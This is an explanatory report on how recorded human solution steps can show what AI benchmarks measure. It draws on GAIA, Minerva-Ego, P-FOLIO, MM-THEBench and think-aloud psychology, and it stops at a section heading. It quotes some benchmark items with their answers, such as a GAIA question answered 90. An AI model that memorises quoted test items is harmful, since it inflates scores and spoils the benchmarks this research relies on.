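# Using human reasoning chains to establish what AI benchmarks measure

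## What a benchmark score is meant to show and what recorded reasoning adds

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each question or task, with its answer key, is called an item. Developers run a system on all the items, count the correct answers and publish the percentage, which is the system's accuracy. Accuracy measures only how often the system's answers matched the key. But most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or theory of mind (working out what other people believe), and readers take a high score as a sign of that ability.

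Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the ability it is supposed to represent. In psychology, a "construct" is an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, and that a test is meant to measure through behaviour. Validity applies to a particular interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one interpretation but not another. For example, a high score on school arithmetic problems may be good evidence that a system can do school arithmetic but poor evidence that it reasons logically about anything else.

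One way to gather evidence is to have people solve the items, record the steps they take to reach each answer, and work out from those steps which abilities the items call on. The method comes from educational testing and cognitive psychology. AI researchers have taken it up mostly since 2023.

### Why accuracy does not identify the ability

Suppose a benchmark of "visual reasoning" contains a photograph of an iron railway bridge and asks in which decade the bridge opened. The correct answer is the 1880s. The designer imagines a solver who notices the riveted lattice girders and cut-stone piers, knows roughly when engineers built that way, and settles on a decade. But a solver can earn the same mark by recognising the bridge and recalling the date, by reading the year in a caption if the photograph has one, or, with web access, by looking the picture up.

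A real benchmark comes close to this invented item. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than thirty models on dating buildings from 55,546 photographs collected from Wikipedia, with a year's page views as a proxy for each building's fame. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came within five years of the true date for 58% of the buildings with more than 100,000 views, and for 24% of those with fewer than 100. ResNet-50, a standard image network without a language model's store of facts, did slightly worse on the famous buildings (9%, against 12% on the obscure ones), which counts against the explanation that famous buildings are easier to date by eye. Recognition therefore probably explains much of Gemini's advantage on them. But this inference is about groups of photographs, and the score does not show whether a system dated any single building from its roofline or recalled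 the date from an encyclopedia article.

Text items have the same problem. Task 15 of bAbI, an older collection of simple reading puzzles, is meant to test deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, adds some facts about sheep and cats, and asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) grouped these items by which models got them right and which got them wrong. Items with the same answer almost always fell into the same group. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. If the scores depended only on deduction, the groups should have little to do with which animal is the answer. Models apparently differ in which animals they tend to name, and an average over the whole task hides this.

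Some items hardly require reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate steps and distinguishes it from two simpler ways to reach a correct answer: retrieving a memorised text and following a learned association. An item in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering it depends on having met the term, which can hardly be derived from the description. An item in CommonsenseQA asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the option "populated areas" can be chosen by its association with "people".

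More direct evidence comes from asking solvers for their rule as well as their answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as tables of numbers, got 77.1% right, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%. The team then read the stated rules and found that about 27% of o3's correct grids, in a run where it could also use Python, came with an unintended or wrong rule, against about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, for example, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the correct grid, but its stated rule was to list the least frequent colour codes,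 sort them and return the second smallest.

That comparison is limited because roughly 19% of the human rules behind correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody has tested whether people given number tables would take similar shortcuts. On the picture version of the puzzles, accuracy understated what o3 had grasped, rather than overstating it. The model produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles.

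### Five kinds of validity evidence

Test designers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Their main reference in the United States is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It recognises five sources of validity evidence. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, puts each source as a question, and the questions carry over to the bridge benchmark:

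- **Test content.** Do the items sample the whole of the ability? A benchmark with nothing but European railway bridges would cover a small corner of visual reasoning.
- **Response processes.** Do test takers go through the mental operations that the interpretation of the score assumes?
- **Internal structure.** Do the answers to different items hang together as the theory predicts? The bAbI groups are evidence of this kind, and they count against the deduction reading.
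- **Relations to other variables.** Do scores go up and down with other measures of the same ability, and less so with measures of different ones?
- **Consequences of testing.** What follows when people interpret and use the scores as the developer proposes?

Human chains, the recorded steps people took to reach an item's answer, belong to the second source. Padilla and Benítez (2014) report in *Validity evidence based on response processes* that the 1999 edition of the *Standards* described response-process evidence as concerning the "fit between the construct and the detailed nature of performance". That edition was the first to treat such evidence as a separate source. Researchers can collect it by asking test takers about their strategies, keeping successive drafts of a piece of writing, tracking eye movements or timing responses.

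Two of the studies that Padilla and Benítez describe show what such evidence can do. The developers of a Massachusetts test of adult mathematics and reading worried that examinees might be guessing without reading the items, or running out of time. They measured response times and could largely reject both explanations. In the other study, Castillo and Padilla interviewed people about how they answered a questionnaire on family support. The questionnaire's users had assumed that people living alone and people living with others arrive at their answers in the same way, but the interviews did not support this assumption. The same score could therefore mean different things in the two groups, and this concern is greater when one of the groups consists of language models.

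Evidence of this kind is scarce even in human testing. Padilla and Benítez cite a survey of validity papers in which 1.8% examined test takers' response processes, and their own search of journals since 1999 found only 63 relevant articles. Such evidence is unnecessary if a benchmark's developers claim only that a system can date bridges and users do not care how, since any solution route (a sequence of steps that reaches the correct answer) will do. It is needed when the claim is about a process, as it is with "visual reasoning" and most of the other ability names on AI benchmarks.

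### What benchmark developers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of current practice. It started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences through 2024. A keyword search, an automated screen and a manual check narrowed these to 445 articles that introduced a language-model benchmark, which 29 experts coded using a common questionnaire.

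Of these articles, 78.2% define what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% cover contested concepts such as "harmlessness", which have many competing definitions or no clear one. Of the benchmarks, 61.2% treat their target as a composite of several abilities. Only 53.4% of the articles present any evidence for construct validity, even though the reviewers counted generously, accepting authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

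These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the articles, and agreement beyond chance averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is moderate at best. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the coding error would have to be very large for the true figure to be acceptable when the measured one is 53.4%.

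A common form of support, used in 32.4% of the articles, is a human baseline, meaning the score that people get on the same items. A baseline shows that people can solve the items, but not how they solve them. Bean and colleagues come closer to the present method in their worked example, GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Its creators attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest annotating how much of each skill every problem demands. Recorded human solutions give annotators firmer evidence for those judgments than the wording of the question alone.

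### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A statement such as "this item tests knowledge of building styles" can mean at least three things.

1. People used the ability on this item.
2. Nobody and nothing can solve the item without the ability.
3. A particular AI system used the ability when it answered.

An item can have several solution routes, each of which requires certain abilities. The claim that people use an ability to solve the item is true if the routes the recorded solvers took require it. The claim that the ability is necessary is true only if every possible route requires it. The claim that an AI system used the ability depends only on the route the system took on that occasion.

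Suppose five people date the bridge. Four reason from the girders and piers, and the fifth recognises the bridge from a holiday. The four chains, if accurate, establish that people used knowledge of building styles on this item. The fifth refutes the necessity claim, since one successful route without that knowledge is enough. If the fifth person had never seen the bridge, all five chains would have agreed and the necessity claim would have seemed to hold. That agreement would be weak evidence, because if one solver in ten would take a different route, the chance that none of five independently chosen solvers takes it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A system that has taken in a large part of the web, or that reads a picture's colours as numbers, may also have routes that people lack.

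People confuse the three claims because necessity, if it held, would connect the other two. If the item were impossible to answer without knowledge of building styles, and lucky guesses were ruled out, a correct answer from any system would show that it had used that knowledge. Human chains do not establish necessity, though they occasionally refute it. They do give direct evidence for the claim about people, and they describe the intended route specifically enough that one can look for it in an AI system's behaviour.

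The claim about the AI system therefore needs evidence from the system itself. Lin argues that a test validated on people does not stay valid merely because a language model can give plausible answers to it, since changing the respondent changes what the score could mean. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how one defines an ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from the philosophy of psychology. On the causal account, the ability must exist inside the test taker, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. The inferential account requires only that the evidence warrant a given interpretation and use of the score. The nomological account defines an ability by its relations to other abilities and to observable results, so researchers test a measure by checking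 whether it correlates with other measures as the theory predicts.

Freiesleben favours the nomological account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute. That seems reasonable for claims about a system's general abilities. The account helps less with a single item, because a system that usually reasons about girders may still have remembered this particular bridge.

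### Human chains and model traces

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. These model traces can look very much like human chains, which record the steps of a person who solved the item and are written down by that person or an observer. The two are easy to mix up in a dataset. A human chain can be evidence of how people solve the item, while a model trace is, at most, evidence of how that model solved it. If a language model writes out the steps a person would supposedly take, the result is still a model trace, because no person took those steps.

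Model traces and people's written accounts also differ in whether they help produce the answer. As Nwadike and colleagues explain, a model that writes out steps can store partial results in the text and condition its later computation on them, so the trace can be part of how it reaches the answer. A person often writes an account after reaching the answer, in which case the account plays no part in reaching it. Both kinds of record can misrepresent the process behind them. The rules in the ConceptARC study were a third kind of record, because the models gave them as part of their answers and not in their traces. Beger and colleagues had to check separately whether the rules matched the grids, and found that they did in over 90% of the cases they examined.

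The method begins with annotators, who solve the benchmark items and record their steps. Researchers judge whether each record accurately reflects the annotator's thinking, a problem psychologists have studied through think-aloud procedures, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. The researchers then use the steps to assign capability labels, which identify the abilities each item draws on. These labels are often laid out in a Q-matrix, a table of items against abilities. Next, the researchers check how closely independent annotators agree on the labels and test the labels against the scores of people and AI systems. For this test, they can use statistical work such as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks. Finally, they compare the human steps with what an AI system does on the same items.

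## How annotators record the steps to an answer

Annotators can write a solution as a paragraph, fill in a form, or number their steps and link them to moments in a video. For some recent benchmarks, they correct steps that a language model has drafted. The format matters because researchers later assign capability labels from the record and can label only the steps it includes.

### Paragraphs and cited premises

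In the simplest format, whoever writes the question also writes a paragraph explaining how to answer it. *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from MINERVA, an earlier video benchmark. The question asks how many passes the white team made right before its first goal. The writer found the goal at 00:42, watched the play leading up to it and counted two passes, the second to a player who then shot. The writer then checked the replay and saw the puck go in off another white player's stick, so the shot was a third pass and the answer is three.

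The paragraph preserves the first count, the check and the correction, which a tidier format might drop, but it doesn't mark the steps. One reader might treat the replay as a separate step and another as part of the counting, so any statistic about the number of steps depends on the reader. The writer also doesn't have to say which observations support each conclusion.

P-FOLIO, a set of human-written solutions to logic problems, records each step as a conclusion, the numbers of the premises or earlier steps that support it, and the name of an inference rule. In one problem, the annotator is given five premises about computer monitors in a laboratory and must judge the statement that a monitor called LG34 does not have a resolution of 1080p. The first step cites premise 5 (LG34 is in the lab) and premise 2 (all the lab's monitors are discounted) and concludes that LG34 is discounted. The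 next step cites that conclusion and premise 3 (discounted monitors have a resolution of 1080p) and concludes that LG34 has that resolution, so the statement is false. The annotator never cites premises 1 and 4, which shows that this solution did not need them.

In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked whether such citations are complete. They had OpenAI's o3-mini translate each step's conclusion into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about "all" and "some". An automated solver then tested whether the conclusion followed from the cited premises alone. Of 386 solutions, 202 (52.3%) passed every check. In the others, 230 steps failed, but 191 followed once the solver could use all the problem's premises. The annotators had usually drawn a sound conclusion but cited only some of the premises it needed. Ansari and Liza read the remaining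 39 steps themselves and found 21 errors in human reasoning, 11 mistranslations into logic and 7 errors in the dataset's annotations.

People probably leave out premises that seem too obvious to mention. This is a problem for capability labels, because noticing that a premise applies may be one of the abilities needed to answer a question.

### GAIA's log of steps, tools and time

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, used a form instead of a paragraph. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants that can search the web, read files and run code. The questions are conceptually simple for people but can be tedious to work through. The researchers wrote the first ones and gave them to paid annotators as examples. Each annotator who wrote a new question then answered it and logged the steps, the tools and the time. This is the log for one question, lightly reworded:

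| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | According to the website of the NIH (the US National Institutes of Health), how many people actually enrolled in the January–May 2018 trial on *H. pylori* in acne? |
| File | None |
| Level | 1 |
| Steps | 1. Google "nih". 2. Open the first result, nih.gov. 3. Type "h pylori acne" into the site's search box. 4. Under "More", choose "Clinical Trials". 5. Open the trial on *H. pylori* and acne. 6. Check that it ran from January to May 2018. 7. Switch to "Tabular View". 8. Scroll to the actual enrolment and note the number. |
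| Step count | 8 |
| Answer | 90 |
| Time taken | 8 minutes |
| Tools used | Web browser |
| Tool count | 1 |

Almost every step in the log is an action an observer could have seen, and the only judgement is the check on the dates. The annotator didn't record why they started at the NIH's front page instead of searching for the trial directly. They had also just written the question, presumably after finding the trial's page, so they may have recorded a route they already knew. Someone without that knowledge might have tried several searches first. A researcher can infer from the log that answering the question involves web navigation and reading a table, but has to guess at any reasoning about where to look.

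Mialon and colleagues used the step and tool counts to sort the questions into three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Guideline | Questions in GAIA | Average time for people | New questions valid as written | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tools, or one tool and at most 5 steps | 146 | 6.8 minutes | 75% | 94% |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 steps and a combination of tools | 245 | 10.5 minutes | 68% | 92% |
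| 3 | Any number of steps and tools | 75 | 17.7 minutes | 47% | 87% |

The acne question has eight steps, too many for Level 1 under this guideline. But the count depends on how finely the annotator divided the work. Merging the first three steps into "searched the NIH site" and the last two into "read the enrolment from the table" would leave five, within the limit. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that "step" and "tool" have no single definition, and they describe the levels as "not hard constraints". They might put a question with fewer than ten steps at Level 3 if it needs complicated web navigation. Assigning a level therefore takes judgement as well as counting. The step counts reflect effort to some extent, since questions with more steps took annotators longer. The link between time and the number of different tools was less clear.

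Two new annotators then answered each question independently. A question was valid if both agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Of 623 new questions, 68% needed no repair, and the team corrected or removed the rest. A typical fault was failing to specify which version of a web page a question referred to. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of annotator time, including validation and repairs. For 466 questions, that is about 930 hours.

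The validators' form had fields for their answer, whether it matched the original and the cause of any mismatch, but none for their steps. This was enough to find ambiguous questions, but recording the steps would have helped a study of abilities, because three people answered each question and GAIA has a route from only one of them. Both validators might have found the acne trial through a general search engine, and the form would have no record of it. As with the railway bridge in the previous section, a single chain cannot show how much people's routes vary. The developers also published the logs for only 166 questions and kept back the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard.

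### Minerva-Ego's timestamps and objects

A GAIA log lists what the annotator did, but a reader who wants to check a step has to repeat it. In Minerva-Ego, raters (the benchmark's term for annotators) had to point to the evidence. The benchmark has 1,160 multiple-choice questions about 156 videos from kitchens, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the cooking. The videos last from ten seconds to 75 minutes. The raters were native English speakers with graduate degrees, and each wrote the question, five answer options and the chain together. Nagrani and colleagues gave them these rules, among others:

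- The question must require at least two of twelve listed skills. The list includes counting, other arithmetic, reading text, recognising objects and actions, tracking changes of state, and reasoning about goals, causes and "what if" cases.
- The rater must number the steps of the chain.
- In the chain, "I" means the rater and "user" means the person with the camera. In the question, "I" means the person with the camera.
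- The chain must contain at least one timestamp and at least one reference to an object of interest, and the rater must refer to the same object in the same way each time.

The raters could see outlines of the labelled objects in the video, so an object reference can link to a specific region of the picture. For one question, the rater had to count the lemons the user shaved with a grater. In the first two steps of the chain, the rater sees the user start on one lemon at 02:57 and another at 04:17. In the third, the user puts away the grater at 06:06 and the remaining lemons at 06:40, and the rater concludes that the answer is two. A reader can check the second lemon by going to 04:17, and the third step shows that the rater kept watching to rule out a third lemon. On average, a chain has 122 words, 6.3 timestamps and 2.8 objects. The researchers later used the object references to give AI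 models hints about where and when to look.

These chains list the moments that mattered, in order, but still leave out the search for them, including the stretches of video that the rater skimmed and any miscounts along the way. Because the raters wrote the questions, they may have built a question around moments they had already noticed, so that there was little search to record. The rules also favour perception over inference, since only observations have timestamps. Another question is about why a green and white mat moved. The rater notes that the user picked it up just before it moved at 00:48, and concludes that it moved because the user picked it up. The chain locates the observation to the second but records any causal reasoning only with the word "because".

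The annotators' answers were checked more thoroughly than their chains. A second group of annotators tried to answer the questions. When they got one wrong, a third group compared the two sets of annotations and changed the question, the options or the chain if necessary. A chain with a faulty step could therefore pass if the second annotator still chose the right option. Nagrani and colleagues did this work entirely by hand to avoid "model bias". They used language models only afterwards, to find questions that a model could answer without the video.

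### When the skill list comes before the question

When raters must write questions that require at least two listed skills, finding that every question in the benchmark does so mostly confirms that they followed instructions, rather than showing what understanding a video involves. A rater who sets out to write a counting question will probably label it "counting" and then write a chain in which someone counts, so the label partly records what the rater wanted the question to test.

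It is also partly a finding, because the chain can turn out differently from the plan. The chain for the mat question suggests that solving it takes little more than recognising the action of picking something up, although a question that starts with "why" looks like a test of cause and effect. Someone who read the chain without knowing the author's intention might not label it as causal reasoning. The raters could also choose which skills to use, and their choices were uneven. Reading, cause and effect, and goal reasoning each ended up with fewer than 50 questions. We can learn more from these counts about which questions are easy to write for kitchen videos than about which skills people need to understand the videos.

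GAIA's developers worked in the opposite order. Their instructions to question writers called for reliable sources, short answers that would not change, and no ambiguity, but did not list any abilities. They derived the capability categories afterwards from the tools that annotators had logged. Those labels are closer to a finding, although the instructions still influenced them. For example, the developers recommended combining several sources for the harder levels, which makes web browsing more likely.

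To find out how much the labels reveal beyond what the questions were designed to test, researchers could ask people who have never seen the skill list to solve the questions and record their own chains. Minerva-Ego's developers came close to this when they had twelve other raters, who had not seen the videos before, answer the questions for a human baseline. These raters got 91.8% right, but they only chose one of five options, so we don't know how they reached their answers, and the same is true of GAIA's validators.

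### Chains that a model drafts and a person corrects

Writing chains by hand is slow, and many existing benchmarks have answers but no steps. Some developers therefore pay people to check steps drafted by a language model.

*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 questions about images and videos from eight existing datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the steps for each question and classified each step as knowledge, perception, reasoning or a combination. An annotator then went through the steps in order, checking each one's type, description and content, and whether it was necessary. The annotator also added missing steps and judged whether the whole chain and the final answer were correct. After five minutes on a question, the annotator could mark it "Too Complex", and the research team would then inspect it and repair or remove it if needed.

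The necessity mark shows that the drafted route needs a step, though other routes may not. Huang and colleagues wanted each chain to consist of steps that a solver cannot omit, but an annotator who looks at one drafted route can only judge whether that route still works without the step. For example, a solver may need to read a scale to compare two measurements, but not to compare the lengths of two bars by eye.

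The checking took about 120 person-hours, or a little over five minutes per question. Finished chains averaged 4.17 steps, so each step got less than 80 seconds, including the time to understand the question. The team inspected a random 10% of each annotator's work. If fewer than 10% of the sampled annotations broke the guidelines, the team corrected those and accepted the rest. If between 10% and 30% did, the annotator had to revise everything. If more than 30% did, the team discarded all of that annotator's work and had the questions relabelled. An annotator with an error rate just under 10% would pass, and most of the errors would stay in the dataset.

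*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 1,000 harder problems, taken from science and mathematics Olympiads, each with several images. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept those with the correct final answer. If all 16 failed, they added the official answer or a solution sketch to the prompt and had the model try again. The drafts kept in those cases explain an answer the model already had.

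The annotators were graduate students or experts in the field, with competition experience and training to at least bronze-medal standard. They studied a written tutorial, then took a 30-item test that required at least 80% agreement with an expert's judgements. They checked each draft's concepts, calculations and clarity, whether any important step was missing, and whether the reasoning led to the stated answer. They then accepted the draft with minor edits, revised it substantially or rewrote it. Their guidelines were to choose the "least intrusive" action that would give a good result, but to prefer rewriting if the draft's structure made that difficult. An auditor working independently of the first annotator reviewed each problem, and a senior reviewer settled serious disagreements.

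Chen and colleagues report high agreement on whether the annotations were correct, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.86. It is less clear how much human effort was saved, because they report about 20% in the main text and about 60% in the appendix.

### Why the draft's route tends to survive

These procedures produce checked solutions, which can be very useful for grading a model's steps but are different from human chains. Neither procedure has annotators solve the question before seeing the draft, and none of OMIBench's five checks covers whether the annotator would have solved it the same way. If the draft takes an unusual but valid route, even a perfectly careful annotator will find nothing to correct. This report therefore counts the result as a model trace that a person has approved, unless the annotator discarded the draft and wrote a new solution.

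The results of MM-THEBench are consistent with this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy on the image questions, at 67.9% and 67.3%, but Gemini's written steps covered 70.2% of the steps in the reference chains, while GPT-5's covered 59.2%. Gemini may write out its work more fully. It also drafted the reference chains, so another likely explanation is that the corrected chains still follow its way of solving the questions. Huang and colleagues do not treat Gemini's scores as evidence of better reasoning for this reason.

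Annotators are not always careful, and a draft can influence them even when it is wrong. In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people reviewed suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions, which they could check against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they flagged a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those favourable towards it.

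Reading numbers from a table is much simpler than checking an Olympiad solution, so the effect may not be the same size for reasoning chains. The incentive still applies, and is probably stronger, because an annotator who replaces a route has to write a whole new solution. Expertise might help, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which found that crowdworkers drifted towards a model's suggestions on ambiguous material, leaves open whether specialists would do the same. OMIBench's medal-level annotators may well be better at resisting a bad argument, but that does not make them more likely to replace a good one with their own.

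Beck and colleagues point out that high agreement between annotators can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestions. Two annotators who both approve a draft agree that it is correct, but their agreement doesn't show how either of them would have solved the problem.

A simple remedy is to have annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label texts with attributes of their speakers, did this, and the model was still useful at that point. In earlier large batches, the labels people applied were mostly right, but for many labels they missed about half of the cases, and the model found some of these. For reasoning chains, an annotator could solve the question, write down the steps and then compare them with the model's draft. The draft might then reveal omissions, such as the uncited premises in P-FOLIO, without supplying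 the steps. This would use up much of the time that drafting saves, since few people can solve an Olympiad problem in the five minutes that MM-THEBench's annotators had for each question.

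## Whether a recorded chain matches the thinking behind it

A chain that a person wrote without help from a model can still misrepresent how that person reached the answer. It may leave out steps they took, which hides abilities that the item calls on, or include steps they didn't take, which leads researchers to label abilities that the solver never used. Psychologists have argued about both kinds of error since at least the 1920s, as part of a wider dispute over how far to trust what people say about their own minds.

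### What people can report while they solve a problem

Think-aloud research still relies on the account that Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They assume that people can report only what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to, or what they can later retrieve from long-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head at some point holds the carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in short-term memory, and can say both aloud. But they can't say how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they retrieve the sum in one step and only the result reaches short-term memory.

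Whether speaking changes the thinking depends, on this account, on what the researcher asks for:

| Level | What the solver does | Example | Predicted effect on solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says thoughts that are already in words | Speaking the numbers during mental arithmetic | None |
| 2 | Puts other thoughts into words, without explaining them | Describing moves in a sliding-tile puzzle | Slower, but with the same steps |
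| 3 | Selects, explains or justifies thoughts | Giving a reason for every move | The steps themselves may change |

The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit these predictions. In a 1973 study, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart solved about as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took roughly 50% longer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while working on logic proofs with 64 who worked silently, and found that both groups explored much the same routes, including the unsuccessful ones. Asking for reasons, however, improved performance. Gagné and Smith (1962) had people justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons and did better on a harder version afterwards, apparently because the request made them plan. An annotator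 who has to justify every step may likewise solve an item more carefully than usual, and the chain would then describe that more careful solution.

Even good reports have gaps. People recognise a face or a word without noticing the features they used. With practice, they stop being aware of the intermediate steps of a task, so a beginner may report a step that an expert cannot. People tend to fall silent when a problem gets difficult, and they soon forget passing thoughts. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol (a transcript of someone thinking aloud) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A step's absence from a chain is therefore weak evidence that the solver didn't need it.

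Reports given after the task depend more on memory. They are most reliable when the task was short and the question comes immediately afterwards and concerns one particular attempt. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" prompts people to work out what they probably did. Leading questions are also risky. A solver who is asked whether they used a subgoal could say yes without remembering one, so an unprompted mention is better evidence. Similarly, annotators who are asked to tick the skills they used could tick a skill without remembering using it.

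### When people explain their own judgements

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected cases in which people confidently gave the wrong causes for their actions. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

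A 1931 experiment by Maier more closely resembles solving a benchmark item. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help, and every one of them credited that hint instead.

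Nisbett and Wilson argue that people build such explanations from general beliefs about what causes what, not from a memory of their thinking. They point out that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment often gave the same wrong explanations as the participants. They acknowledge that some participants may have been right that another influence mattered more, and that the studies don't show that people could never report accurately, for instance if a researcher interrupted them partway through the process.

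Ericsson and Simon reply that these experiments asked for the wrong kind of information. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what a think-aloud transcript records. The experiments instead mostly asked people afterwards why they had responded as they did. A shopper never considered what they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order, so they had no such comparison to remember. Ericsson and Simon also note, as others tend not to, that everyone in Maier's study who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who didn't mention it had experienced the solution as arriving all at once.

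This is a good defence of thinking aloud on problems with several conscious steps. It is less reassuring about benchmark chains, because annotators often include reasons in them. In the railway bridge example from the first section, "I can see riveted lattice girders" reports what the annotator attended to, but "I chose the 1880s because of the girders" is a claim about what caused a judgement, like the shoppers' claims about the stockings. Perhaps the photograph just looked like the 1880s to the annotator, who then cited the girders because they are a sensible reason for that date.

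If five annotators dating a photograph all cited its girders, their agreement would add little evidence that they had used the girders, since someone who had never seen the photograph might suggest the same reason. An annotator might also infer the right explanation rather than recall it, and *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that an accurate report doesn't prove that a person had conscious access to the process. A correct inference would still produce the right capability label, but nobody can tell from the chain alone which inferences were correct. A more direct test would be to hide the girders and see whether new annotators date the photograph less accurately.

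### Whether thinking aloud changes the solving

Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies in a 2011 meta-analysis and found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Ericsson was testing a prediction of his own theory, so independent evidence is valuable. A pooled result can also hide exceptions. Describing something such as a face makes people worse at recognising it later, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) distinguishes free thinking aloud from the procedures that produce this effect, which specify what people must describe. The distinction matters for picture and video benchmarks because their annotators often have to describe what they see.

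In the largest single experiment, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Scaling up the think-aloud method*) recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. They asked 640 of the players to think aloud and gave the other 60 no such instruction. Each player had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Software monitored the think-aloud group's voices every 20 seconds and reminded anyone who had gone quiet to speak.

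| Measure | Thinking aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 49% | 53% |
| Average response time | 125.1 seconds | 117.7 seconds |

The difference in response time was statistically significant, while the difference in problems solved narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067). The study had only 60 silent players, so it remains plausible that thinking aloud reduces the share of problems solved by a few percentage points.

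For capability labels, it matters more whether people solve the problems in the same way. The same problems tended to be slow in both conditions (average response times per problem correlated at 0.95). The pattern of which problems people got right was also about as similar between conditions (a correlation of 0.79) as between two random halves of the think-aloud group (0.83). If speaking had led many people to use a different method, some problems should have become relatively easier or harder. This evidence is indirect, since the same problems could be difficult under two different methods, but it agrees with the earlier comparison of logic proofs.

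Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. Further exclusions left 4,947 attempts from 541 people. The discarded attempts may well include many in which the solver saw the answer quickly or was too absorbed to talk. If so, the remaining transcripts over-represent slow, verbal solving.

The researchers then turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation the player considered. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A player might try 6 × 4 = 24, notice that 2 and 8 are left over, and go back. They might then find 8 × 4 = 32, 32 − 6 = 26 and 26 − 2 = 24. The graph would show an abandoned branch and a successful one.

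Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts into graphs by hand, which took each more than eight hours on average. They compared their graphs with those of seven language models by counting the changes needed to turn one graph into another. All seven models matched the human coders less closely than the two humans matched each other, although the ranges overlapped considerably. For the full analysis, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest detectable errors. It coded everything in under two hours for $74. Coding by hand at the two researchers' pace would have taken 816 hours.

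Even when a model's graph differed a lot from a human's, it usually contained the path to the answer, so the abandoned branches are probably the least reliable part of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

### Checking reports against choices and reading

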